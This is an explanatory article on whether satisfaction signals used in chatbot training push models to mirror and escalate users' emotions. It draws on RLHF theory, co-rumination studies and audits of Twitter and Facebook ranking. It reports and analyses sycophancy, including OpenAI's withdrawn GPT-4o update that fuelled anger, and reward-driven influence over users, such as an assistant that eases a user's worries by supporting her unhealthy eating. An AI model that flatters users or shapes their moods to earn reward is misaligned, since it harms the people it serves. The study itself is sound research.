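# Do user-satisfaction rewards teach dialogue systems to mirror and amplify users' emotions?

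## What are satisfaction signals, and what counts as mirroring or amplifying a feeling?

A satisfaction signal is any measured user behaviour that a company takes as a sign of approval. For chatbots, the usual ones are a click on a thumbs-up button, a heart reaction, a long conversation and a return visit. Companies collect these signals from millions of people, and some use them to train their chatbots or to decide which version to release. The worry is that people who are upset, angry or elated approve of replies that match their mood, that training on approval makes a chatbot match moods more closely, and that users then feel those moods more strongly.

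The question became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the update as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

### How users' reactions get into a chatbot

A large language model is first trained to predict text. This pretraining, on an enormous amount of writing, enables it to continue almost any passage but doesn't teach it to answer people helpfully as a habit. Developers teach it that in three further steps, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard pipeline. First, the model learns to imitate example answers. Second, people compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and developers train another model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will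 prefer. Third, in reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from straying too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies tend to repeat it with fresh data.

The reward model usually scores each reply and uses the difference between two scores to predict which reply a person will prefer. If the replies score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't include the reasons for a choice, so a correct answer, a warm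 tone and a shared grievance can all earn the same one-point lead.

In ordinary RLHF, paid annotators with written guidelines choose between replies. Satisfaction signals replace or supplement their choices with feedback from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. The researchers labeled a million replies by whether a user had given each one a heart, then trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart. During reinforcement learning, that estimate had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. OpenAI has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one reward among several.

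A company can also use a signal later, to choose which version to release. In an A/B test, it assigns some users at random to a new version and others to the current one, then compares what they do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a line of Meta chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The two main measures were engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the amount of activity per active user. OpenAI uses small A/B tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

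A release test doesn't change a chatbot's parameters, but it does determine which version is released. Suppose engineers build five candidates that happen to differ in how they answer upset people, and keep the one that users come back to most. That version has whatever brought users back, even if nobody trained for it or noticed it.

Some systems fall in between. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters. Their chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and a reward model built on user behaviour picked which one to send. The chatbot itself was not trained further. At Meta, Nie and colleagues predicted whether users would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and used those predictions to help choose training examples for the next round.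 They judged the predictions too easy to game for direct use in reinforcement learning.

### What each signal records

A thumbs-up rates a single reply, but users don't give them out evenly. Nie and colleagues found that people often skip the button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it once they get a concrete answer. They also press it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues also found that reward models trained on users' signals relied too much on the sentiment of earlier turns and too little on the quality of the last reply, so the scores may partly reflect the mood the user was already in.

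Hearts are rarer and more specialised. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received one, and that hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. Hearts are therefore rather poor evidence of what a frightened person wants halfway through a conversation, though they are decent evidence of a pleasant ending.

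Session length can be measured without the user pressing a button. Chai's developers counted the user's messages per session and labelled a reply engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. In the simplest version, one was enough. Meta checked whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Both measures count anyone who continues, including someone who writes back to argue or because they cannot sleep.

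Researchers decide by convention when a session ends. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot with a more relational manner, starts a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The choice of cut-off made little difference in that experiment, where the more relational manner raised the number of sessions by 7.3% with a 60-minute cut-off and by 7.1% with a 90-minute one.

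Retention is whether a user comes back after a set time, which varies between studies. Irvine and colleagues count users who are active on a given day after their first conversation, usually the thirtieth. *Sports Agent* (2026), a report on a sports-data chatbot, counts those who return exactly seven days after their first visit. Han and colleagues count anyone active between days 8 and 14. Retention figures from different products are therefore not directly comparable.

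Retention also describes a person's behavior over a period of days, during which they may have read hundreds of replies, so it is hard to tell which replies influenced whether they came back. To measure thirty-day retention, a company has to run the same chatbot for the same users for thirty days. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than hearts. Retention is therefore better suited to being a release test than a training reward. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI presents return visits as a sign of usefulness and rejects time spent as a measure of success.

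The quick signals and the slow one are somewhat correlated. Han and colleagues compared users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in the second week, controlling for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product probably give more hearts and also stay longer, so a chatbot trained to collect hearts won't necessarily keep its users.

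### Four replies to one upset message

Affect means a person's emotional state, or the emotion expressed in a text. Psychologists often describe it by valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. *Affect and Mindfulness as Predictors of Change in Mood Disturbance*, a study of yoga for cancer survivors, gives an everyday example of each combination: energy is pleasant and high-arousal, calmness is pleasant and low-arousal, tension is unpleasant and high-arousal, and tiredness is unpleasant and low-arousal. Panic and rage, like tension, are unpleasant and high-arousal. A chatbot's affect means only the emotion expressed in its wording, whether or not it feels anything.

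Suppose someone writes, "My manager tore my work apart in front of everyone. I can't stop shaking. I'm going to email the whole company tonight and resign." Here are four invented replies.

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Mirroring | "That's horrible. I feel sick just reading it. What an awful, humiliating day." |
| Cheerful | "You've got this! Tomorrow is a fresh start, and I bet your work is fantastic!" |
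| Validating but steady | "Most people would be shaken by that. The job can wait until morning. What did your manager object to?" |
| Sycophantic | "You are plainly the most capable person there. Resigning in front of everyone is the right decision." |

Mirroring means that the chatbot's expressed emotion rises and falls with the user's. A single reply can only hint at this, because the same chatbot would also have to sound calm with a calm user. Amplification within a single reply means that the chatbot expresses a stronger emotion than the user did, for instance by calling the user's situation the cruellest thing it had ever heard of. Escalation is amplification over a conversation, where the user's own emotion grows from turn to turn because of the replies, so a researcher has to look at how the user's emotion changes to detect it.

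The cheerful reply would suit this user and one who had just won a prize about equally well. Positivity drift occurs when training makes a chatbot more cheerful regardless of what the user feels. Matching can also be partial. A quiet, sorrowful answer to a panicking user matches the message's negative valence but has lower arousal.

Emotional validation is a term from psychotherapy. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes it as communicating that a person's responses "make sense and are understandable". The steady reply validates the shaking and leaves the resignation open. In the earlier experiments that Kuo and colleagues review, validation lowered negative emotion or left it about the same, while invalidation tended to raise it. They suspected that anger might be an exception. Angry people already feel sure of their judgement and are inclined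 to act, so telling them that their anger makes sense could intensify it. Their own experiment could not test this well, because only eight of the 126 students named anger or disgust as their strongest feeling before the validation. The students had heard a story of rejection, and a message on a screen then told each one that most others had felt the same.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when correction or doubt is called for. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, and the sycophantic reply in the table contains both, in an even tone. Researchers also use the term more loosely. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), for example, counts "uncritical mirroring or reinforcement of the user's emotional state" as an affective form of sycophancy. The narrower meaning is more useful for weighing evidence, because a test can show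 that a chatbot endorses a rash plan without showing that its mood follows the user's.

### A small model of escalation

Two equations make these differences exact, using numbers invented for illustration. Let u be the user's distress, where 0 is neutral and 1 is the level at the start of the conversation. Let a be the distress the chatbot expresses, which is negative when the chatbot sounds cheerful.

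a = b + g·u

next u = p·u + h·a

The chatbot's usual tone with a neutral user is b, and g is how strongly its tone follows the user's. The share of the user's distress that lasts into the next turn on its own is p, and h is how strongly the chatbot's tone affects that distress. Substituting the first equation into the second gives next u = (p + h·g)·u + h·b. When b is zero, each turn multiplies the user's distress by p + h·g.

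Take p = 0.7 and h = 0.4. Left to itself, the distress would shrink by 30% a turn. The outcome with a chatbot depends on g:

| How closely the chatbot follows (g) | Multiplier per turn | User's distress after five turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (perfect mirroring) | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 1.2 (overshoot) | 1.18 | 2.29 |

A chatbot can increase a user's distress without ever expressing more distress than the user does, because the distress that lingers and the distress that comes back from the chatbot can add up to more than the user started with. Distress grows when g exceeds (1 − p)/h, which is 0.75 here, so even a chatbot that expressed slightly less distress than the user would escalate it. This result depends heavily on h. If h were 0.2, perfect mirroring would give a multiplier of 0.9, and the distress would fade, but more slowly than it would without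 the chatbot.

Positivity drift changes b and leaves g unchanged. If the chatbot still mirrors perfectly but becomes uniformly more cheerful, with b = −0.2, a user who starts at a distress level of 1 reaches 1.12 after five turns instead of 1.61, and one who starts at 0.5 falls to 0.32. The chatbot still follows every rise and fall in the user's distress one for one, so a company can't tell from a brighter average tone whether its chatbot has begun to mirror more.

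Distinguishing b from g requires replies to people in many different moods. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) comes close to such a measurement for people writing stories with a language model. The model's turns were on average 0.093 more positive than the people's on the study's valence scale, a difference that corresponds to b. Valence also carried over from one writer's turn to the other's, with an overall slope of 0.16. This slope is closer to g, although its strength differed by direction, and sadness in a story is not the same as a user's own distress.

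The equations oversimplify in an important way by treating a cheerful reply as soothing for everybody. Research on invalidation suggests that a person who feels brushed off may become more upset. In reality, h would differ between people, and quite possibly between anger and fear.

### The four links

The claim that satisfaction rewards teach chatbots to mirror and amplify feelings is a chain, and it needs all four of its links.

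1. Users reward matching. People who are upset, angry or excited have to give more thumbs, hearts, further messages or return visits to replies that share the feeling than to steadier ones.
2. Training absorbs this. The reward model, or the choice between versions, has to pick up the preference and raise g. The cleanest evidence is a comparison between otherwise identical chatbots trained with and without the signal.
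3. Deployed models show it. The higher g has to survive the safety training and standing instructions that also shape a product. Finding a chatbot that mirrors does not establish the second link, since language models copy the style of a conversation anyway. Nie and colleagues saw the average number of emojis in replies climb from 0.2 to 0.48 during reinforcement learning, even though they had removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored.
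4. Users' feelings move as a result. For any effect h has to be above zero, and for escalation p + h·g has to exceed 1. Evidence for this link has to come from the users themselves, from their later messages or from what they report about how they feel.

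## Why might a reward for satisfaction favour matching the user's feelings?

A language model can give somewhat different replies to the same message, and only some of them match the user's mood. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common, so if replies that match the mood tend to score well, the model will produce them more often.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a formal version of this idea. They studied agreement with a user's false beliefs, but their proof applies to any behaviour that can be scored on a bounded scale, such as how closely a reply matches the user's mood on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not study moods, so applying the theorem to them extends their work.

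### Training amplifies whatever goes with a high score

Take one message and all the replies that the model might give to it before reinforcement learning. In the idealised form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward, and β is the optimisation strength, which is how hard training pushes towards high rewards and away from the starting model. If m is the score for some behaviour, its average changes by exactly

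change in average m = Cov(m, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's replies. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Z is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common if, among the replies the model already gives, it tends to come with a high value of e^(βr).

When optimisation is weak, the change in a behaviour is roughly β times its covariance with the reward. If each reply either matches the user's feelings or doesn't, matching becomes more common when matching replies have a higher mean reward than the rest, and less common when they have a lower one.

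Suppose that 30% of the starting model's replies to an upset message match the user's mood. Each of these earns a reward of 1, every other reply earns 0.5, and β is 2. The matching replies get a total weight of 0.3 × e², or 2.22, and the others get 0.7 × e¹, or 1.90, so matching rises from 30% to about 54%. Swapping the two rewards changes the weights to 0.82 and 5.17, and matching falls to about 14%. Whether matching rises or falls depends on which replies earn the higher reward, and that has to be measured.

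Training also has a larger effect when the model already matches the user's mood in some replies and not in others. With the original rewards, a model that started out matching the user's mood in only 2% of its replies would reach about 5%.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the effect that average rewards suggest, because e^(βr) gives enormous weight to very high rewards, even rare ones. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. To illustrate with numbers, suppose every matching reply earns 1, while nine in ten of the others earn 0 and the tenth, a superb steady reply, earns 3. Matching replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. At β = 0.5, matching rises from 30% to 34% of replies. At β = 2, it falls to 7%, because superb replies now make up most of the total.

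Choosing the best of several drafts, as the Chai developers did, has a similar effect, with the number of drafts in place of β. In the extreme case where every matching reply outscores every non-matching one, choosing the best of four drafts would raise the share of matching replies from 30% to 76%, since a matching draft is chosen whenever there is one. If matching replies always scored lower than the others, the share would fall below 1%.

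The argument so far concerns a single message, but mirroring is a pattern across users. If replies that sound distressed get higher rewards from distressed users and lower rewards from calm ones, training ties the chatbot's tone more closely to the user's. If cheerful replies get higher rewards from all users by about the same margin, training makes the chatbot more cheerful with everyone, which is positivity drift. Both can happen at once. If cheerfulness raises the reward from every user but raises it less for upset users, weak optimisation makes the average tone more cheerful and also strengthens the mirroring.

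### Where a gap in the rewards could come from

A modest preference among raters is enough to produce the figures above. Under the usual formula for converting reward scores into choice probabilities, people pick the matching reply 62% of the time if its reward is 0.5 higher than the alternative's.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the reward model can fit people's choices perfectly, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing one. Replies that match the user's feelings could therefore win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than steady replies. If nine in ten matching replies beat a steady reply 60% of the time, and the tenth, which joins in the user's panic, lost 99 times out of 100, matching replies would win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average reward would still be slightly lower,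 and weak training would make them rarer.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a rater may favour agreement. The rater may choose the reply that seems more supportive or "emotionally aligned with the user", even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they don't test this. Users who leave thumbs or hearts are always rating replies to their own prompts.

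Their experiments used factual questions with a wrong guess attached, such as whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising. For each prompt they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and correction had the higher score on the rest. When they had a separate model draft more candidates and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. They also derived a penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, but did not test it.

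These results support the mechanism well, though for beliefs rather than moods. However, the instruction to support the user may have made the replies more encouraging as well as more likely to agree. Shapira and colleagues did not control for how positive the replies sounded, so part of the gap could be a reward for tone.

Another possible source is the rater's mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that paid annotators under sustained strain come to favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and mirror the emotion. If strained people supply 20% of the ratings, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a reply, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of such replies. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, because it is always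 in the same direction. The shift corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12, which at β = 2 would raise matching from 30% to about 35%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the proposal, and their figures of 20% and 15 points are illustrative. Most of the evidence that annotators work under strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from ranking chatbot replies. One of their five predictions is that annotators' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, but checking this requires companies' private records. The pilot they plan would test their measures of emotional style by putting 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, but it could not show that strained annotators had caused any of the differences it found.

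Upset users give satisfaction ratings while they are upset, and their messages usually show it. A reward model could therefore learn that certain tones score well after certain kinds of message, and mirroring requires this link. By contrast, the prompt doesn't show whether an annotator is exhausted from earlier work.

### What clicks, long sessions and return visits would favour

A thumbs-up from the earlier user, who wants to email the whole company and resign, records what they think within seconds of reading a reply, before any regret about sending the email. They could give it to a reply that shares their outrage, praises the plan or brings some relief.

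Session length is a more clearly biased measure of satisfaction, because a user who has calmed down may stop writing. Rewarding longer sessions would favour a reply that keeps the grievance going over one that settles the matter in one turn, though it would also favour a good question about what happened.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why a company cannot infer value from session length. They model a person scrolling through social media as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and, if it appeals, goes straight on to the next. The considered self decides whether to visit at all, but during a visit it can choose to stop only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. They compare the company to a party host who sees guests finishing the potato chips and refills the bowl, when some of them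 hoped the host would take it away.

Let q be the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more, and k the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Let v be the value of an item, on a scale where spending the time elsewhere is worth 1. If the person visits, then on average

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + k/(1 − k)

net value of a visit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − k/(1 − k)

The term k/(1 − k) lengthens the session and lowers its value by the same amount. The results below use q = 0.8 and v = 1.5.

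| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (k) | Items per session | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 (the person stays away) |

The company can observe the length of a session but not its value. A rise from five items to six might mean that value has dropped from 2.5 to 1.5, or that the content has improved. With k at 0 and q at 0.83, sessions also average six items, but the value of a visit is 3. The company can't tell these two cases apart using only data from within the session.

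Kleinberg and colleagues designed their model with streams of posts in mind. For a chatbot, an item would be one exchange, and sharing a grievance seems a plausible example of one that keeps the impulsive self engaged. The model doesn't fit conversation perfectly, because it treats items as independent, whereas each turn of a conversation depends on the one before.

Retention looks like a better measure in this model, because the considered self decides whether to come back. As the pull of the content increases, sessions lengthen steadily until a visit is no longer worth it. The person then quits "cold turkey", which is why the last row of the table drops to zero. A company that watched only session length would get no warning. Retention is still a coarse guide, because the person returns whenever a visit is worth more than nothing. The third row, with the longest sessions and almost no benefit,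 would pass a retention test just as the first would. A chatbot could keep users while intensifying their distress, provided they got enough out of the visits in other ways.

### Changing the person who gives the reward

Training can adapt a chatbot to a user's existing preferences, but the chatbot can also change the state in which the user judges its replies. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving the person a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, and the person may score the same action differently in different states.

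On one definition, a reward creates an incentive for influence when every strategy that maximises it makes the person's state develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. The definition doesn't require the system to intend this influence. Training only has to reinforce replies that happen to put people in a more generous state.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one loses the system 100 points but turns Bob into a believer, who gives 100 points for each one after that. The system breaks even over two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a change of state allows a high enough average reward afterwards, the change is worthwhile when reward is added up over a long enough period, however much is lost at first.

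Shorter periods solve only part of the problem. Clickbait gains a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimises only for its next reward keeps serving it, while one that optimises over a longer period would stop. For chatbots, the choice of signal partly determines which kinds of influence are rewarded. Training on single clicks gives little reward for slowly changing someone's mood, but it also ignores the harm that a gratifying reply does the next day. Training on whole conversations or return visits would account for more of that harm, but it would also reward slower forms of influence.

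The emotional state that earns the most reward depends on what is measured, and it need not be distress. A reward for session length favours keeping people upset if upset people write more messages, while a reward for hearts favours cheering them up if contented people give more hearts. In Carroll and colleagues' example of an assistant trained on a user's future satisfaction, Alice has asked for help with eating healthily. Easing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continual encouragement, so the assistant ends up supporting her unhealthy eating. This leaves her calmer but worse off by the standard she started with.

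A reward model fixed in advance can instead preserve preferences that the user would later question. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose personal reward model reflects what its user, Charlie, wants at the outset. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the reward favours encouraging them, even if Charlie would later have questioned them. By the same logic, a reward model built on people's clicks during a crisis would preserve the preferences they had at the time. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either risked rewarding unwelcome influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

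### Friends who dwell on their problems together

Psychologists have studied a similar trade-off between friends. Co-rumination means repeatedly discussing a problem together at length, focusing on its causes and the bad feelings around it. Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007) summarises a 2007 study by Rose and colleagues, in which girls who co-ruminated more became more depressed and anxious over time, but their friendships improved. The better friendships then led to more co-rumination. Among boys, friendships improved without the rise in symptoms.

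The girls' results resemble the effect a satisfaction reward might have. Users tend to give hearts and return when they feel close to a chatbot, and if closeness grows along with distress, rewarding closeness would also increase distress. Unlike a friend, a chatbot also doesn't tire of the subject.

Later studies disagree about whether distress and closeness rise together in the same person. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021) followed 1,504 adolescents over four years. When they co-ruminated more than usual, they reported on average more anxiety, more depressive symptoms and more closeness, though some reported only more distress and others only more closeness. *More benefits than costs* (2026), a study of 510 Dutch adolescents, found that those who generally co-ruminated more were both more depressed and closer to their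 friends. But when an adolescent co-ruminated more than usual, only friendship quality rose, and co-rumination didn't predict later changes in depression or friendship quality. An earlier study of 83 girls, *Clarifying co-rumination*, also found that co-rumination was associated with depressive symptoms but didn't predict an increase in them. Unhappy adolescents may co-ruminate more because they have more to talk about.

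The effect may depend on how distressed people already are. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* reports that feeling supported went with a relative increase in depressive symptoms over time in pairs of best friends who had relatively many symptoms, and with a relative decrease in other pairs. Co-rumination is only a speculative explanation for this difference. Most of the research is also on young people. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* cites a meta-analysis of 38 studies that covered ages 12 to 22.

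On the other hand, distressed people usually want to feel better. Even people who co-ruminate generally hope to understand the problem and ease the feeling. If they reward whatever brings relief, a steady reply should outscore one that shares their panic, and training would weaken mirroring. A desire for relief explains the warm endings that attracted hearts at Meta at least as well as a desire for shared misery does. Anger may be different, since an angry person may want an ally more than relief.

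An experiment with friends allows a rough comparison. In *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination* (2023), Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues brought 172 pairs of friends into a laboratory and had one friend in each pair talk for eight minutes about a serious problem. They told 90 pairs to co-ruminate by staying on the problem, going over it repeatedly and digging into the negative emotions. The other 82 talked as they normally would. On a seven-point scale, the co-ruminating friends rated the conversation as more stressful and upsetting, averaging 2.6 against 1.9 for the others.

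Both friends then rated how understood and cared for they had felt. The listeners gave higher ratings after co-ruminating. The friends with the problem, who are in the position of a chatbot's user, rated their listeners about equally highly either way, even though co-ruminating made the conversation more upsetting for them. However, the ratings averaged 6.3 out of 7, so they had little room to rise.

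## What did ranking by engagement do to emotion on social media?

Social media companies were optimising for users' reactions long before chatbot developers were. A feed's ranking algorithm predicts what a user will do with each post, such as click, like or reply, and combines the predictions into a score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the prediction for one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for Pinterest, where people browse and save images. Meta did much the same for its chatbot, weighting predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety.

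### Twitter's ranked feed against a chronological one

The most detailed evidence on emotion comes from an audit of Twitter in February 2023. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all their tweets in random order and rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

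People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system. Comparing the engagement-ranked feed with the chronological one controls for this, because both depend on whom a person follows.

The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied among themselves.

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
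|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 | +0.37 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The difference in readers' sadness is far smaller and would place the average ranked tweet above about 54% of the chronological ones. Readers also felt slightly happier with the ranked tweets (+0.12). The ranked tweets were more hostile to the other political side (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about that side (−0.17) and a little better about their own (+0.08).

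Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06), and they wanted ranked political tweets less than chronological ones (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms use A/B tests to find the algorithms that bring people back, and pleasant feelings seemed likely to do that. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more angry, anxious and sad.

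Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what participants said they wanted. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the reader's opponents. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore remove anger they dislike but leave anger they share, which is the kind a sympathetic chatbot would express.

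The audit covers only one moment, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general, and people who rate every tweet read more carefully than people who scroll. Milli and colleagues didn't measure anyone's mood beforehand, so they couldn't test whether angry people got angrier feeds than calm people did. In terms of the earlier equations, they found a shift in b, the usual tone, towards anger, but didn't measure g, which mirroring would change.

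A feed can become more upsetting even when users object to what it shows them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), an audit of the same platform under its new name, proposes that Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. Nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. It would apply equally to a chatbot rewarded for longer sessions, because arguing with the chatbot also lengthens a session.

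### How likes teach people to express outrage

Ranking changes which posts people see, but reactions also change what people write. A person posting is roughly like a chatbot during reinforcement learning, since both produce text, receive a score and adjust. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) fitted reward-learning models, first developed to explain animal behaviour, to four large social media datasets and found that the models described people's posting well.

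In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues applied the idea to moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained an outrage classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines dragging a passenger off a plane.

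When an outraged tweet received twice as many likes and shares as usual, its author expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This estimate controls for how often people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets. The effect was smaller in people with longer histories on Twitter, who may already have learned what their followers liked. For negative sentiment in general, the effect was weaker among the political users and absent among the others.

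These are correlations, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. Participants learned to express whatever earned likes, as we would expect a chatbot to do based on the covariance argument.

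Participants also learned from example. In the first experiment, some had scrolled through a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage. On their first turn, before receiving any likes, they picked an outraged tweet by odds of about five to one. Language models also copy the tone of the text they are given, with or without a reward.

Brady and colleagues measured only what people wrote, and someone can learn to sound outraged without feeling it. The researchers suggest that social media may separate the outrage people express from the outrage they feel.

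### Facebook's weights for emoji reactions

In early 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions". According to leaked internal documents reported by Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), it gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. "Angry" and "Sad" reactions counted as much as "Love". Facebook then scaled the points by how close the poster was to the person responding.

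Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. Its staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post in response, so the weights partly reflected how much each kind of feedback led people to post.

The change raised the number of daily users, their time in the feed and revenue. But in November 2018 a researcher at Facebook found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and saw the same pattern for 13 other publishers and sites. The social media team of one Polish political party told Facebook that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. The feed rewarded authors much as Brady and colleagues' participants were rewarded, and professionals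 deliberately adapted their posts.

CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* (2021), which draws on the same leak, quotes a Facebook researcher who wrote in 2019 that much of what generated engagement left users "divided and depressed". Other staff found that "Angry" and "Haha" reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic political posts. Facebook cut "Angry" from five points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it decided to cut it to zero. Leaving closeness aside, 100 likes and 20 angry reactions would have earned a post 200 points in 2018, 130 after the first cut and 100 after the second.

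The reversal shows that a company can stop rewarding one emotional signal while keeping the rest. The effect of the reversal on users' feelings is unclear because neither news report includes measurements of mood before and after it. Facebook's spokesperson told CBS News that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

### Experiments that changed the feed

An experiment on Facebook in January 2012 tested whether emotion in a feed spreads to its readers. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. When they hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. Hiding negative posts reduced the share of negative words by 0.07 points. Both effects were tiny,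 at about 0.02 standard deviations, and a count of emotional words is only a rough guide to how the writers felt.

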